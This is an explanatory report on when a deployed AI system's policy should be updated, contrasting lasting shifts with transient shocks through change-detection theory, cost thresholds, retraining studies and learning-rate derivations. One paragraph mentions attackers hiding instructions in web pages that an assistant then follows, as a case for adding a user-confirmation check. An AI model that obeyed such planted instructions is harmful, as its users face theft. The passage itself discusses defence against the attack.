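# Telling lasting shifts from transient shocks before updating a deployed AI policy

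## What it means for a deployed system to face a shift or a shock

A deployed AI system works under conditions that its developers do not control. Users change what they ask for, companies change the software that the system calls on, and feedback that favoured one behaviour starts to favour another. If the system can still learn after release, each change raises the question of whether to update its behaviour or wait. The right answer depends mostly on how long the new conditions will last, which nobody has yet observed when the change first appears.

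The problem is older than AI. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the mathematics of detecting changes in a stream of data to Walter Shewhart and E. S. Page, who worked on industrial quality control. A factory manager has to stop the line often enough to catch faulty parts, but not so often that the factory makes very little. A learning system has a further difficulty because it responds to an alarm by changing its own behaviour to suit the new data, and the conditions that produced those data may be about to end.

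### Policies, updates and the places that hold them

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do, such as which answer to give to a request. Part of a chatbot's policy is in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and part is in the text the model receives with each request. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a policy as a set of weights plus a "harness", its word for everything around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), the accumulated memory, libraries of skills, and the code that connects them.

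An update is any change to the policy that lasts beyond the interaction that prompted it. If a user writes "shorter, please" and the next answer in the same conversation is shorter, that isn't an update, because following such requests was already part of the policy. But if the assistant also saves a note that this user likes short answers, and next week's conversation starts with that note in the assistant's context, the policy has changed.

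Online learning after release means making updates of this kind from experience as it arrives, where ordinary training works through a fixed collection of data once. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* gives much the same working definition and counts memory, revised instructions and changed weights alike. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, slightly simplified,

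π(t+1) = f(π(t), H(t)),

where π(t) is the policy at time t, H(t) is the record of requests, answers and rewards up to then, and f is the rule that produces the next policy. Nothing stops f from returning the old policy unchanged. When it should do so is the question here.

Where an update is stored affects how many people it reaches and how easily it can be undone. A note about a user in their memory file affects only that user, from the next conversation on, and the user can usually delete it. But if an operator (the company running the product) adds "keep answers under 150 words" to the system prompt, everyone who uses the product gets shorter answers at once, and removing the line brings the old behaviour back.

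A reward model is a separate model that predicts how people would rate an answer, and developers use it to score the main model's answers during training. Changing the reward model doesn't affect users until the next round of training. That training changes the main model's weights, so the effect can reach every user and alter behaviour unrelated to the original feedback. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) adds an agent's tools and overall architecture to the list of things that can change.

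An update to a model's weights is harder to undo than a change to a store of documents the model consults. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from such a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A developer can restore an earlier saved copy of the weights, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since that copy was saved.

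### How deployed systems learn in 2026

Most large models still run on fixed weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, points out that telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change its weights. One reason weights stay fixed is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network already knew. Another is that malicious users could steer a model that learned from every remark.

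Little had changed by October, when Chen and colleagues assumed frozen weights. They judged retraining after every session too expensive, and noted that training on a handful of recent interactions weakens a model's general abilities. There are exceptions in the laboratory, such as the experiments in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), where a language model repairs a damaged copy of itself and then edits its own weights.

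Some products retrain their models often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they ship a new version of the code editor Cursor's model as often as every five hours. Memory is a more familiar way for a product to adapt. Claude saves notes by default on individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and ChatGPT revises its notes in the background, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains. So a typical assistant of late 2026 learns from day to day through text stored outside the model, and its weights change when the developer releases a new version.

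### Noise, shocks, shifts and two harder cases

A regime is a period in which the process producing the data stays the same. The data still vary within a regime, and that variation is noise. For example, a bakery with the same customers on the same street might sell 190 loaves on Tuesday and 210 on Wednesday, for no reason anyone could find.

When roadworks close a baker's street for two days, sales halve, then recover once the road opens. This is a shock, a change in conditions that reverses too soon for an update to be worthwhile. A baker who responded by dismissing an assistant and cancelling the flour order would be worse off. If a supermarket opens across the road, sales fall by a third and stay down, and a baker who keeps baking the old quantity throws bread away every evening. This is a shift, a change that lasts long enough for an update to be worthwhile.

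Both definitions depend on how much work an update takes, so how long a change lasts doesn't by itself determine whether it is a shift or a shock. Two weeks of unusual demand may count as a shift for a system prompt, which an operator can edit in a minute, and as a shock for the weights of a shared model, which take far more work to change and test. Two engineers working on different parts of the same system could therefore classify those two weeks differently and both be right.

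Some changes are neither clearly lasting shifts nor clearly transient shocks. In gradual drift, conditions change a little at a time, with no single day when the change happens. For example, as younger households replace older ones near the bakery, demand for white bread falls by a loaf or so a month. In recurring change, conditions the system has met before return, as when customers want fruit loaf every December. It then makes sense to keep last year's recipe and order sheet, since relearning them each winter wastes the first week of the season.

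The literature does not use these words consistently. For example, Chen and colleagues call their task streams "drifting", but the streams consist of blocks of 50 tasks with abrupt boundaries. In this report's terms, they are a series of regimes with no gradual drift.

### A daily score for shorter answers

Throughout this report, we use the example of an assistant whose operator computes a daily score of how strongly users ask for shorter answers. The   score is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in normal conditions, where the standard deviation measures the usual distance from the mean. We assume that each day's noise is independent of the next day's and that the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, so the score falls between −1 and 1 on about two ordinary days in three. The operator is considering whether to update the system prompt with an instruction to answer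 more briefly.

In a lasting shift, the mean of this score rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, perhaps because the operator has launched a phone app and more people now read on small screens. In a shock, the score rises by 4 for two days and then the mean returns to 0, perhaps because a popular post dared people to get one-sentence answers out of the assistant.

The shock is much easier to notice than the shift. In normal conditions a score of 4 or more occurs about once in 86 years, so on the first day of the shock the operator can be nearly certain that something has changed. A score of 1 or more occurs on about one ordinary day in six, so the operator will probably not notice the shift on its first day. Yet the operator wants to act on the shift, which is the smaller change, and wait out the shock. Averaging the scores over eight days hides the difference, because the expected average is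 1 in both cases. The difference shows only in the daily scores, which are around 4 on two days and around 0 on the other six for the shock, and around 1 on all eight days for the shift.

### Why the first day cannot settle it

A lasting shift might also be large. Suppose a change has just raised the mean score to 4, and the operator does not know whether it will last or vanish after two days. During those two days, both possibilities produce scores from the same distribution, with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, so any score is equally likely under either. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those likelihoods, which is 1, so the odds do not change. If nine out of ten earlier jumps faded within two days, the odds that this one will fade are still nine to one after the first score and after the second. No statistic computed from these scores can improve on those odds, because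 the first two days of data contain no information about whether the change will last into the third.

In the running example, if the operator knew that every shift raises the mean to 1 and every shock adds 4, a first score of 4 would favour a shock by about 90 to 1. That ratio depends entirely on the assumed sizes, and an operator who has seen few changes has little reason to assume them.

The same limit applies to any design that learns from surprise alone. Google's Titans architecture, as Transformer describes it, attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module adjusts its own weights whenever something surprising happens. A score is more surprising the further it is from what the system predicted, and on the first day that distance can be the same for a shock and a shift.

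Later data distinguish a shift from a shock, and they do so sooner when the change is larger. By the third day the large change has either gone or stayed, and the two cases are four standard deviations apart. An operator who sets the threshold at 2 will be wrong about 2% of the time. Telling a mean of 1 from a mean of 0 takes longer. Even an operator who knew the date of the possible change, and checked whether the average since then was above 0.5, would be wrong 31% of the time after one day and would need eleven days to get the error rate below 5%.

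Knowing the cause of a change can be enough to tell a lasting shift from a transient shock on the first morning. An operator who launched a phone app on Monday has good reason to expect Monday's requests to continue, while one who traces the requests to a popular post has good reason to expect them to fade. An assistant can also ask a user whether "shorter" means from now on, and an operator can ask a sample of users. People do not always know how long their own wishes will last, but their guesses add information that is not yet in the scores.

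### Too early and too late

An operator who updates too early fits the system to conditions that are about to disappear, while waiting too long leaves it fitted to conditions that no longer exist. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that keep evolving in use, stresses the danger of updating too late, on the grounds that training data are finite, the interfaces and constraints around a model keep changing, and a model that never changes gets worse at its job.

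An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of both. They ran an agent built on the model Gemini 3.6 Flash through 50 tasks in which requests lacked details and the agent had to ask for them, then through 50 in which requests were complete and needless questions counted against it. GEPA, an updating method that rewrites a shared part of the system prompt, raised accuracy on the first kind of task by 15.5 percentage points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained by the end of the second block. If the second block had been a shock, the agent would have lost most of what it had learned by the time the first kind of task returned. Another method, Meta-Harness, accepts an edit only if it improves accuracy on a validation check. It kept its gains on the first kind of task but learned nothing useful on the second, finishing 2 points below where it began. With 50 test tasks of each kind,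 the small differences are weak evidence, though a loss of 13 points is harder to attribute to chance.

### The assumption that changes are permanent

Most of the theory an operator might use deals with a different pair of mistakes. Classical change detection weighs false alarms, raised when nothing has changed, against detection delay, the time between a real change and the alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with a series whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. With the alarm threshold at 2, the test detects the change 60 observations later, or about two months later if the data are daily. With the threshold at 1, it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

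Measures of false alarms and detection delay don't capture whether a change lasted. An alarm on the first day of a shock counts as both correct and fast, because conditions did change. The harm comes from the update that follows. These measures assume that changes are permanent, an assumption Veeravalli and Banerjee state openly and keep throughout their survey. They list temporary changes first among their future directions. Nine years later, Xie and colleagues still treated changes that reverse as a separate problem. They called detecting them "fundamentally different" from the case they reviewed, in which a system passes through temporary phases before reaching a lasting new state.

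Most work on temporary changes tries to detect the change before it ends, as one would with a brief signal, whereas an operator deciding on an update wants to let it pass. The operator's problem is closer to detection in the presence of a "nuisance change", which Xie and colleagues mention only briefly. In that problem, the alarm should sound only for the critical change. In the running example, the two-day spike is the nuisance change, and it is four times as large as the critical change, the rise to 1.

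## What it costs to update too early or too late

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to managers, used a funnel and a marble to show how constant correction can make a process worse. A stand holds the funnel above a target drawn on paper. The marble drops through, rolls a little in a random direction and stops near the target, and the experimenter marks the spot. In *Tampering Dynamics*, Georgantzas and Orsini report that Deming credited the idea to another statistician, Lloyd Nelson.

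Deming compared four rules for placing the funnel. Under rule 1, the experimenter leaves it over the target, and the marks form a stable cluster. Under rule 2, the experimenter moves the funnel to offset each miss, so a miss of 3 cm to the right moves the funnel 3 cm to the left. The funnel started over the target, and the miss came from the marble's random roll. The move would be the right correction if the funnel had been badly aimed.

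The harm is easy to calculate along one line through the target. Let a(t) be the funnel's position at drop t and e(t) the marble's random roll, so that the marble stops at z(t) = a(t) + e(t). Rule 2 sets the next position to

a(t+1) = a(t) − z(t) = −e(t),

and the next marble therefore stops at e(t+1) − e(t). In general the output at drop t is e(t) − e(t−1), which is the current roll minus the previous one. The two rolls are independent and have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation). Variances of independent quantities add even when one is subtracted from the other, so rule 2 doubles the variance.

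Suppose the assistant's operator applies rule 2 to the daily score for shorter answers, and can move the next day's score by any chosen amount by editing the length instruction. In normal conditions, this raises the standard deviation of the score from 1 to 1.41. Scores more than 2 away from zero go from about one day in 22 to about one day in six, so most of these bad days come from the operator reacting to noise.

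The other two rules are worse because the variance grows with every drop. Rule 3 also moves the funnel to the side opposite the last miss, but the distance is measured from the target, regardless of where the funnel was. The marble then lands on alternate sides of the target, further and further out. Rule 4 puts the funnel directly over the last mark, and the marble wanders away from the target with nothing to bring it back. Georgantzas and Orsini compare rule 4 to new employees who each learn the job from the person hired just before them, so that small mistakes accumulate.

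Deming called this kind of correction tampering. Pyzdek, in *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, gives the example of a technician who checks a gauge against a standard once and adjusts it by the difference. The Deming Institute's examples include managers who change an organisation's policy after the latest employee survey. An operator who edits a system prompt after each day's feedback is doing something similar.

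### When correction helps

The funnel experiment assumes that the right aim never changes. The chemical engineer John MacGregor objected to this assumption in a short reply, *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (MacGregor, 1990). He accepted the result for stable processes but argued that they are uncommon in industries such as chemicals, where active control had worked very well for decades. *On-Line Process Control* (Kacker and Zhang, 2008) goes further and describes manufacturing and measurement processes in general as usually unstable.

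MacGregor's point also follows from the arithmetic. Suppose the average landing point under the funnel shifts before each drop by a random step with variance w², and the marble's own roll has variance σ². Under rule 1, where nobody moves the funnel, the variance after t drops is σ² + tw², which grows without limit. Under rule 2 it stays at 2σ² + w². If the mean score for shorter answers drifted by about 0.1 a day, the operator would do better with rule 1 for the first 101 days and with rule 2 after that.

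When a single lasting shift raises the mean score to 1, rule 2 does no better than doing nothing. The average squared score is 2 if the operator does nothing (1 from noise and 1 from the shift), and also 2 under rule 2, which removes the shift but doubles the noise. One correction of the right size would bring it down to 1. In the two-day shock, the operator corrects by about 4 after the first day, which works on the second day. By the third day users have stopped asking for short answers, so the correction makes the answers far too short and the mean score is −4.

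Some processes do benefit from correction. *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes a General Electric plant that made a polymer in batches. Some material stayed in the reactor between batches and the plant reused its solvents, so about four fifths of a batch's underlying deviation carried over to the next one. Operators could therefore predict part of the next error and offset it with more or less catalyst. Their rule of thumb was that each extra gallon raised the viscosity by 0.75 units, but the data eventually suggested about 1.5. An operator who followed the rule would have adjusted the catalyst by about twice as much as necessary.

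Adjusting the catalyst cost almost nothing, but many adjustments have a fixed cost regardless of size. Vander Wiel and colleagues describe a version of this problem that George Box and Gwilym Jenkins solved in 1963 for a machine tool that drifts out of position. The cheapest strategy is to leave the machine alone until the forecast error passes a limit, then correct the full error. An update to an AI policy also has a fixed cost, since somebody has to write, test and release it. But the machine-tool model contains no shocks, so an operator who expects some changes to reverse has to include the chance of a reversal in the calculation.

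### A break-even rule

Suppose conditions have just changed and the operator is deciding whether to update today. Let g be the gain from the update for each day the new conditions last, c the cost of making the update, and r the cost of undoing it. Let p be the probability that the change is a lasting shift rather than a transient shock. From today, a shift lasts L more days on average, and a shock lasts S more days.

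An update made at the start of a shift earns gL − c on average. An update made at the start of a shock earns gS − c − r, because the operator also has to undo it. Leaving the policy alone earns nothing by comparison, so updating now has a positive expected value only if

p(gL − c) + (1 − p)(gS − c − r) > 0,

which is the same as

p > (c + r − gS) / (r + g(L − S)).

Only the mean lengths matter here because the gain is the same every day.

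Suppose updating gains 1 unit a day while a change lasts, making the update loses 10 units, and undoing it loses another 10. Updating for a shift that lasts 100 days then gains 90 units, and updating for a shock that lasts 2 days loses 18. Since 90 is five times 18, the operator breaks even with one shift for every five shocks, so the threshold is p = 1/6. If nine in ten past jumps faded, as in the earlier example of a jump to 4, p is 0.1 and an immediate update loses 7.2 units on average. If only eight in ten faded, it gains 3.6.

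The threshold depends heavily on the costs:

| Change to the example | Update if the probability of a shift is above |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Undoing costs nothing (r = 0) | 8% |
| Undoing costs 100 (r = 100) | 55% |
| Each day of delay costs five times as much (g = 5) | 2% |
| Shifts last only 20 days (L = 20) | 64% |

The cost of undoing an update, r, is small for a line in a system prompt, so weak evidence is enough. It is much larger for the weights of a shared model, where it includes any harm the model did before anyone noticed. If making and undoing an update together cost no more than the update would gain during a transient shock, the threshold falls to zero, and the operator should update at once even if the change might last only two days.

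Delay does a lot of harm when the old behaviour is dangerous. Suppose attackers start hiding instructions in web pages, and an assistant that reads those pages follows them. Requiring the assistant to ask its user before acting on a web page is a cautious change. Every day without this check exposes users to theft, so g is large, and an operator who later finds the check unnecessary can drop it. Dropping it is a permissive change that saves users a few clicks a day, but if the attacks are still going on, it exposes them to password theft that can't be undone.

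With the figures in the table, the threshold might be 2% for the cautious change and 55% for the permissive one. An operator who thinks the attacks are 20% likely to continue should therefore add the check, but should not remove it during a lull that seems only 20% likely to last.

If an operator adds a restriction after every scare but removes one only on strong evidence, restrictions pile up, including many added during shocks. Unnecessary refusals and questions also inconvenience users every day, so an operator who adds restrictions on weak evidence should set a date to review each one.

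The break-even rule compares updating now with never updating. It ignores the option of waiting for more data, which can be better than updating now even when p is above the threshold.

### The probability of what?

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) gives the closest published version of this rule. Katz recommends retraining a model when the probability of a shift exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of leaving a stale model in place. This is the break-even rule with r and S set to zero. In his example, an unnecessary retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale forecast costs $500 a day, so retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days.

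Katz suggests halving and doubling each cost to see whether the decision changes. In the example with a threshold of 1/6 (about 17%), halving the cost of making the update lowers the threshold to 12%, and doubling it raises the threshold to 26%. An operator who puts the probability of a shift at 5% or 50% therefore doesn't need a better estimate of that cost.

Katz's treatment of temporary changes is less convincing. He argues that an operator using the rule does not need to know in advance whether a change will last, because the evidence for a short one fades before it reaches the threshold. That works for changes small enough to need many days of evidence. But after a jump of 4 in the daily score, it is almost certain on the first day that something has changed. An operator who used that probability for p would update at once, even if the jump was temporary, whereas the break-even rule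 requires p to be the probability that the change will last.

### Deciding when to retrain, again and again

An operator who runs a predictive model has to make this decision every week or month, and retraining today affects how much a retraining next month would be worth. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the whole series of decisions as one problem. Over T steps, they look for the retraining schedule with the lowest total cost,

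α × (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates at each step,

where the error rate at each step is that of the most recently trained model. The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one step wrong. If α is 0.1, a retraining pays for itself by lowering the error rate by 10 percentage points for one step, or by 2 points for five steps.

The paper also gives an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. Let d be the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained one step apart. A model trained k steps later can have an error rate at most kd lower, and that advantage can last only for the remaining steps. Regol and colleagues show that going from R retrainings to R + 1 therefore saves at most d(T − R)². Once that is less than α, another retraining is not worthwhile.

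From this they conclude that the best schedule has at most T − √(α/d) retrainings, but this limit is one too low. Suppose there is a single step, the old model has a 50% error rate, a new one has a 30% error rate, and the retraining cost α is 0.1. Retraining reduces the error rate by 0.2, which is more than its cost, yet the formula rules it out by giving a limit of 0.29. The argument supports a limit of T + 1 − √(α/d). Under this limit, with eight steps and models that differ by at most one percentage point from one step to the next, no retraining can be worthwhile once α is above 0.64.

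An operator can use the limit to rule out retraining, but not to decide when to retrain. In one of the paper's synthetic datasets, a schedule chosen with perfect hindsight included no retraining once α reached about 0.5, while the published formula ruled it out only above 0.96.

### Estimating staleness and forecasting it

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) describes an earlier method, CARA, which estimates how much worse the current model has become since it was trained. The method assumes that a change in the data matters only if it affects the questions people ask. If an estate agent's customers ask only about mansions, for example, a change in the price of studio flats is no reason to retrain the model. CARA therefore measures the model's errors on recent labelled data, giving more weight to examples that resemble current queries.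 It then subtracts the same weighted error on the training data to get the staleness cost.

CARA has three versions. The first retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, the second when the total staleness cost since the last retraining passes a threshold, and the third at regular intervals. Each version uses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest total cost on past data, and keeps it fixed.

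Regol and colleagues try to forecast future errors as well. Their method, UPF, fits a simple linear regression to the error rates of past models on past datasets. The regression uses the step at which each model was trained, the step at which it was tested, the gap between the two, and how far the average inputs moved between the two latest datasets. It can then predict the error of a model that nobody has trained yet, on data that have not yet arrived.

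UPF puts a probability distribution around each forecast and adds up the remaining costs of retraining now and of keeping the current model. For each option, it finds the total that the cost has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and it recommends retraining if that total is lower for retraining. This pessimistic estimate did better than the median on five of the six datasets where the team tried both.

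The main tests used seven datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays, online reviews and photographs of wild animals, with seven past steps for fitting and eight for deciding. The table gives the total cost (lower is better) over a range of values of α. For CARA and for drift detectors, which are tests that trigger a retraining when they find a change, the columns show the version that did best on each dataset.

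| Dataset | Best drift detector | Best CARA version | UPF | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.810 | 2.715 | 2.578 | 2.422 |
| Moving inputs (synthetic) | 0.389 | 0.384 | 0.383 | 0.372 |
| Moving boundary (synthetic) | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| Flight delays | 2.635 | 2.275 | 2.287 | 2.230 |
| Online reviews | 0.1298 | 0.1294 | 0.1293 | 0.1275 |
| Game critiques | 0.322 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.317 |
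| Wildlife photographs | 3.737 | 3.753 | 3.050 | 2.497 |

UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. UPF's cost was 18% lower than the best alternative's on the wildlife photographs, though from only three trials, and 5% lower on electricity prices. On the online reviews, the difference was too small to matter in practice.

### Why retraining at every detected change is expensive

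The electricity results show the problem with retraining whenever a detector finds a change. ADWIN, a detector that compares older data with newer data, triggered one retraining per run on average. Accuracy was 70%, against 65% for CARA, which did not retrain at all when the retraining cost α was 0.9. A gain of five percentage points over eight steps adds up to 0.4, enough to justify retraining when α was 0.1 but not when it was 0.9. ADWIN triggered retraining in both cases because it does not use α.

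At the higher retraining cost, the total cost was 3.27 with ADWIN, 2.78 with CARA and 2.69 with UPF, compared with 2.68 with perfect hindsight. At the lower retraining cost, ADWIN did better than CARA, with a total of 2.47 against 2.73. UPF's total was 2.24, still well above the 1.93 possible with hindsight. The best schedule at this lower cost retrained 5.6 times on average and UPF only 2.5 times, so UPF's forecasts led to too few retrainings.

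Mahadevan and Mathioudakis found a larger gap in their tests, which also used electricity prices but covered a longer period and a different range of costs. Averaged over that range, retraining on ADWIN's alarms cost 286% more than the best possible schedule. Never retraining cost 17% more, and the threshold version of CARA cost 8% more. ADWIN triggered 20 retrainings, while the best schedule had between two and three.

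CARA saved money partly by accepting more errors. Its threshold version was 68% accurate on electricity prices, compared with 72% for ADWIN, and 66% accurate on a dataset of forest types, compared with 80% for ADWIN. An operator who assigns too high a cost to retraining would save money but get a needlessly inaccurate model.

### Limits of both methods

CARA needs recent labelled examples that resemble the current queries, and its thresholds are set from past data and stay fixed even if later data differ. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also found that CARA did worse than the best schedule when retraining was expensive, because a few badly timed retrainings then cost a lot. Regol and colleagues tested a modified version of CARA that used the model's estimated error instead of the increase in error since training, so their comparison is not a strict test of the original method.

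UPF can learn from new results as they arrive, but it depends on errors following a regular pattern. Errors on the game critiques did not, and UPF chose about the right number of retrainings when the retraining cost was low but put them at the wrong times. Both methods also need a value for α, which few operators know precisely. In a test on the same dataset, the value had to be far off before the total cost rose by more than 1%, and setting it too high did more harm than setting it too low.

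Neither method deals directly with shocks. CARA measures how badly the model is doing now, and a shock can raise that figure as much as a lasting shift does. UPF's only direct measure of recent change is the distance between the two latest datasets, which is the same for a shock and a shift on the first day. Its forecasts extend past patterns, so UPF could allow for short shocks only if its few past datasets happened to contain some. Neither method was tested on a deliberately inserted temporary change, so it is unclear how either would handle the two-day spike.

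### Slow updates and imperfect rollbacks

Retraining also takes time, during which the old model keeps running. If an update takes five days to release, a two-day shock is over before the update arrives, and the break-even threshold in the example rises from 17% to 19%. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) included such delays in 3,933 simulated runs and capped retrainings at 5, 10 or 20 per run. When the model could change only through full retraining, retraining on a fixed schedule beat retraining in response to alarms by 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data, after both sudden and gradual changes. Alarms did better only when conditions kept switching back and forth.

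The schedule won partly because the alarms used their allowed retrainings too early or too late. An error-rate trigger used most of its retrainings on noise before the real change came. ADWIN often missed gradual changes and left many of its retrainings unused. Dasari's accuracy scores deduct nothing for a retraining within the cap, so leaving one unused has no benefit. That helps explain why frequent retraining looks better in Dasari's tests than in those by Regol and colleagues, which penalize every retraining.

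*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) assigns a cost of 5 units to retraining a model and 1 unit to recalibrating it, which rescales its predicted probabilities. Retraining every year for nine years cost 45 units. Acting only on signs of drift cost 12 by the paper's total, but its count of one retraining and two recalibrations adds up to 7. The model's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones fell only from 0.661 to 0.641, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

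Rolling back a bad update should cost even less. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) assume that a rollback costs a fifth as much as retraining, which would lower the threshold in the example to 10%. Their system tests each retrained model on live data before it takes over, and restores the old model if the new one does worse or the data turn out to be corrupted. It can also alert a human without changing the model.

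They expected this system to match or beat simpler policies everywhere, but it beat alarm-triggered retraining, scheduled retraining and no retraining on only four of 13 data streams, and only within a limited range of retraining costs. When a retraining cost no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the test stage, which also made rollback impossible, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. One stream contained a period of corrupted data, the kind of temporary fault that rollback is meant to repair. The system did roll back, but it still did worse than policies that simply kept retraining.

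## Setting the learning rate from noise and rate of change

Retraining and rollback are occasional, all-or-nothing updates. An operator can also change the policy a little every day, without ever deciding whether conditions have changed. In the running example, the operator would keep an estimate of how strongly users currently want shorter answers and set the length instruction to match it. Each day's score y(t) moves the estimate m a fixed fraction K of the way towards that score:

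m(t) = m(t−1) + K × (y(t) − m(t−1)).

The fraction K is the learning rate, or gain. If the estimate is 0 and the day's score is 2, a gain of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.2. A gain of 0 never changes the policy, and a gain of 1 corrects for the full last error, as in Deming's rule 2. The method suits a policy that is easy to adjust, such as a word limit in a system prompt, because it makes a small update every day.

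After many days, the estimate is a weighted average of all past scores. Today's score has weight K, yesterday's has K(1 − K) and the one before has K(1 − K)², so the weights shrink by the same factor each day. Statisticians call this exponential weighting or exponential smoothing. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, measures the memory of such an average by how long a score's weight takes to fall to a tenth of its initial value. That takes 23 days with K = 0.095 and between two and three days with K = 0.62.

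### The series for which exponential weighting is best

Milton Friedman used exponential weighting in 1956 to describe how people forecast their income, but justified it only informally. In 1960, the economist John Muth looked for a kind of series for which exponential weighting would give the best forecast. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* works through his argument with more recent tools.

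Muth's answer was a series that statisticians now call the local-level model. It has a hidden level that takes a random step each day, and a score that shows the level only through noise:

level(t) = level(t−1) + step(t), where the steps have variance w²,

y(t) = level(t) + noise(t), where the noise has variance σ².

The steps and the noise average zero, and they are independent of each other and from one day to the next. For such a series, exponential weighting with the right K has a smaller average squared forecast error than any other weighted average of past scores. In *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, Pollock derives the same forecast another way and shows that it is identical for tomorrow and every later day. That makes sense because a step is permanent and noise lasts only a day.

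The model doesn't account for the two-day shock, which lasts longer than noise but not as long as a step. The lasting shift fits better, even if it is large and rare, because Muth's result depends only on the variance of the steps. A level that jumps up or down by 1 about once every 100 days has the same step variance, 0.01, as one that moves by about 0.1 every day, and the same K is best for both. When jumps are rare, though, a rule that treats large errors differently from small ones can do better than any fixed weighting, which is the reason to use models of abrupt change.

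### Deriving the gain

The right K depends only on q, the step variance divided by the noise variance. To derive it, let the noise variance be 1, so that the step variance is q. Suppose the operator's estimate of today's level has error variance P before today's score arrives. The score is a second estimate of the same level, with error variance 1. The best way to combine two estimates with independent errors is to weight each in proportion to the other's variance, so the weight on the score is

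K = P / (P + 1).

The combined estimate has error variance P/(P + 1), which is also K. The level then takes its next step, which adds q, so the next day starts with P = K + q. After enough days K stops changing, and putting K + q in place of P gives K² + qK − q = 0. The positive solution is

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2.

This is the steady gain of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) describes the day-by-day version, in which the gain starts higher if the operator knows little. With q = 0.01 and no earlier data, the gain is 1 on the first day, 0.50 on the second and 0.34 on the third. These gains depend only on the two variances and the number of days, so even a very surprising score does not change them.

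If the level moves by about 0.1 a day and the noise has standard deviation 1, then q is 0.01 and K settles at about 0.095. If the daily steps are as large as the noise, q is 1 and K is about 0.62. In QuantEcon's example, the noise is five times as large as the steps and K is 0.18.

The learning rate K should rise when the underlying value moves faster and fall when the observations are noisier. Starting from q = 0.01, doubling the standard deviation of the steps raises K from 0.095 to 0.18, while doubling the standard deviation of the noise lowers it to 0.05.

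### What a fixed gain costs

When conditions stay the same, any gain above zero adds error because the estimate follows the noise. The estimate's own variance settles at K/(2 − K) times the noise variance. The next score brings fresh noise, so the variance of the forecast error is

1 + K/(2 − K) = 2/(2 − K)

times the noise variance. That is 5% more than the unavoidable minimum with K = 0.095 and 45% more with K = 0.62. With K = 1 it is twice the minimum, as in the funnel experiment.

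A gain (K) that is too low can add much more error than one that is too high. If the level moves by about 0.1 a day, the error variance is 1.11 with K = 0.095 and 1.46 with K = 0.62. If it moves by about 1 a day, the variance is 2.62 with K = 0.62 but 6.57 with K = 0.095, because the low-gain estimate falls far behind the level.

The next table shows the average estimate at the end of each day in the running example, using both gains, for the two-day shock of 4 and for the lasting shift to 1. The estimates start from 0.

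| Day | Shock, K = 0.095 | Shift, K = 0.095 | Shock, K = 0.62 | Shift, K = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 2.47 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 3.42 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

With the lower gain, the shock raises the estimate to 0.72 in two days, while the shift takes 13 days to raise it that far. If the operator shortens answers whenever the estimate is above 0.5, then on average the shock would trigger this on the second day, and answers would stay short until the end of the sixth, four days after users stopped asking for short ones. The shift would not trigger it until the seventh day. With the higher gain, the estimate covers 94% of the shift in three days, but it also rises to 3.4 during the shock.

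A fixed K adjusts the estimate by the same fraction of every error, whatever the cause, so a K small enough to filter out the spike is too small to track the shift quickly. To keep the average estimate below 0.5 throughout the shock, the operator would need a K below 0.065. The estimate would then take at least 35 days to cover 90% of the shift.

### Telling noise from real movement

To set K, an operator has to estimate q. The spread of the scores is not enough because noise and steps both increase it, but the order of the scores helps distinguish the two. The next score is usually lower after one that is high because of noise, while after a step up it is as likely to be higher as lower.

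The difference between one day's score and the previous day's is

y(t) − y(t−1) = step(t) + noise(t) − noise(t−1).

Today's noise raises today's difference and lowers tomorrow's by the same amount. Pollock shows that the differences therefore have variance w² + 2σ², and that neighbouring differences have a covariance (the average of their product) of −σ². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

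−σ² / (w² + 2σ²) = −1/(2 + q).

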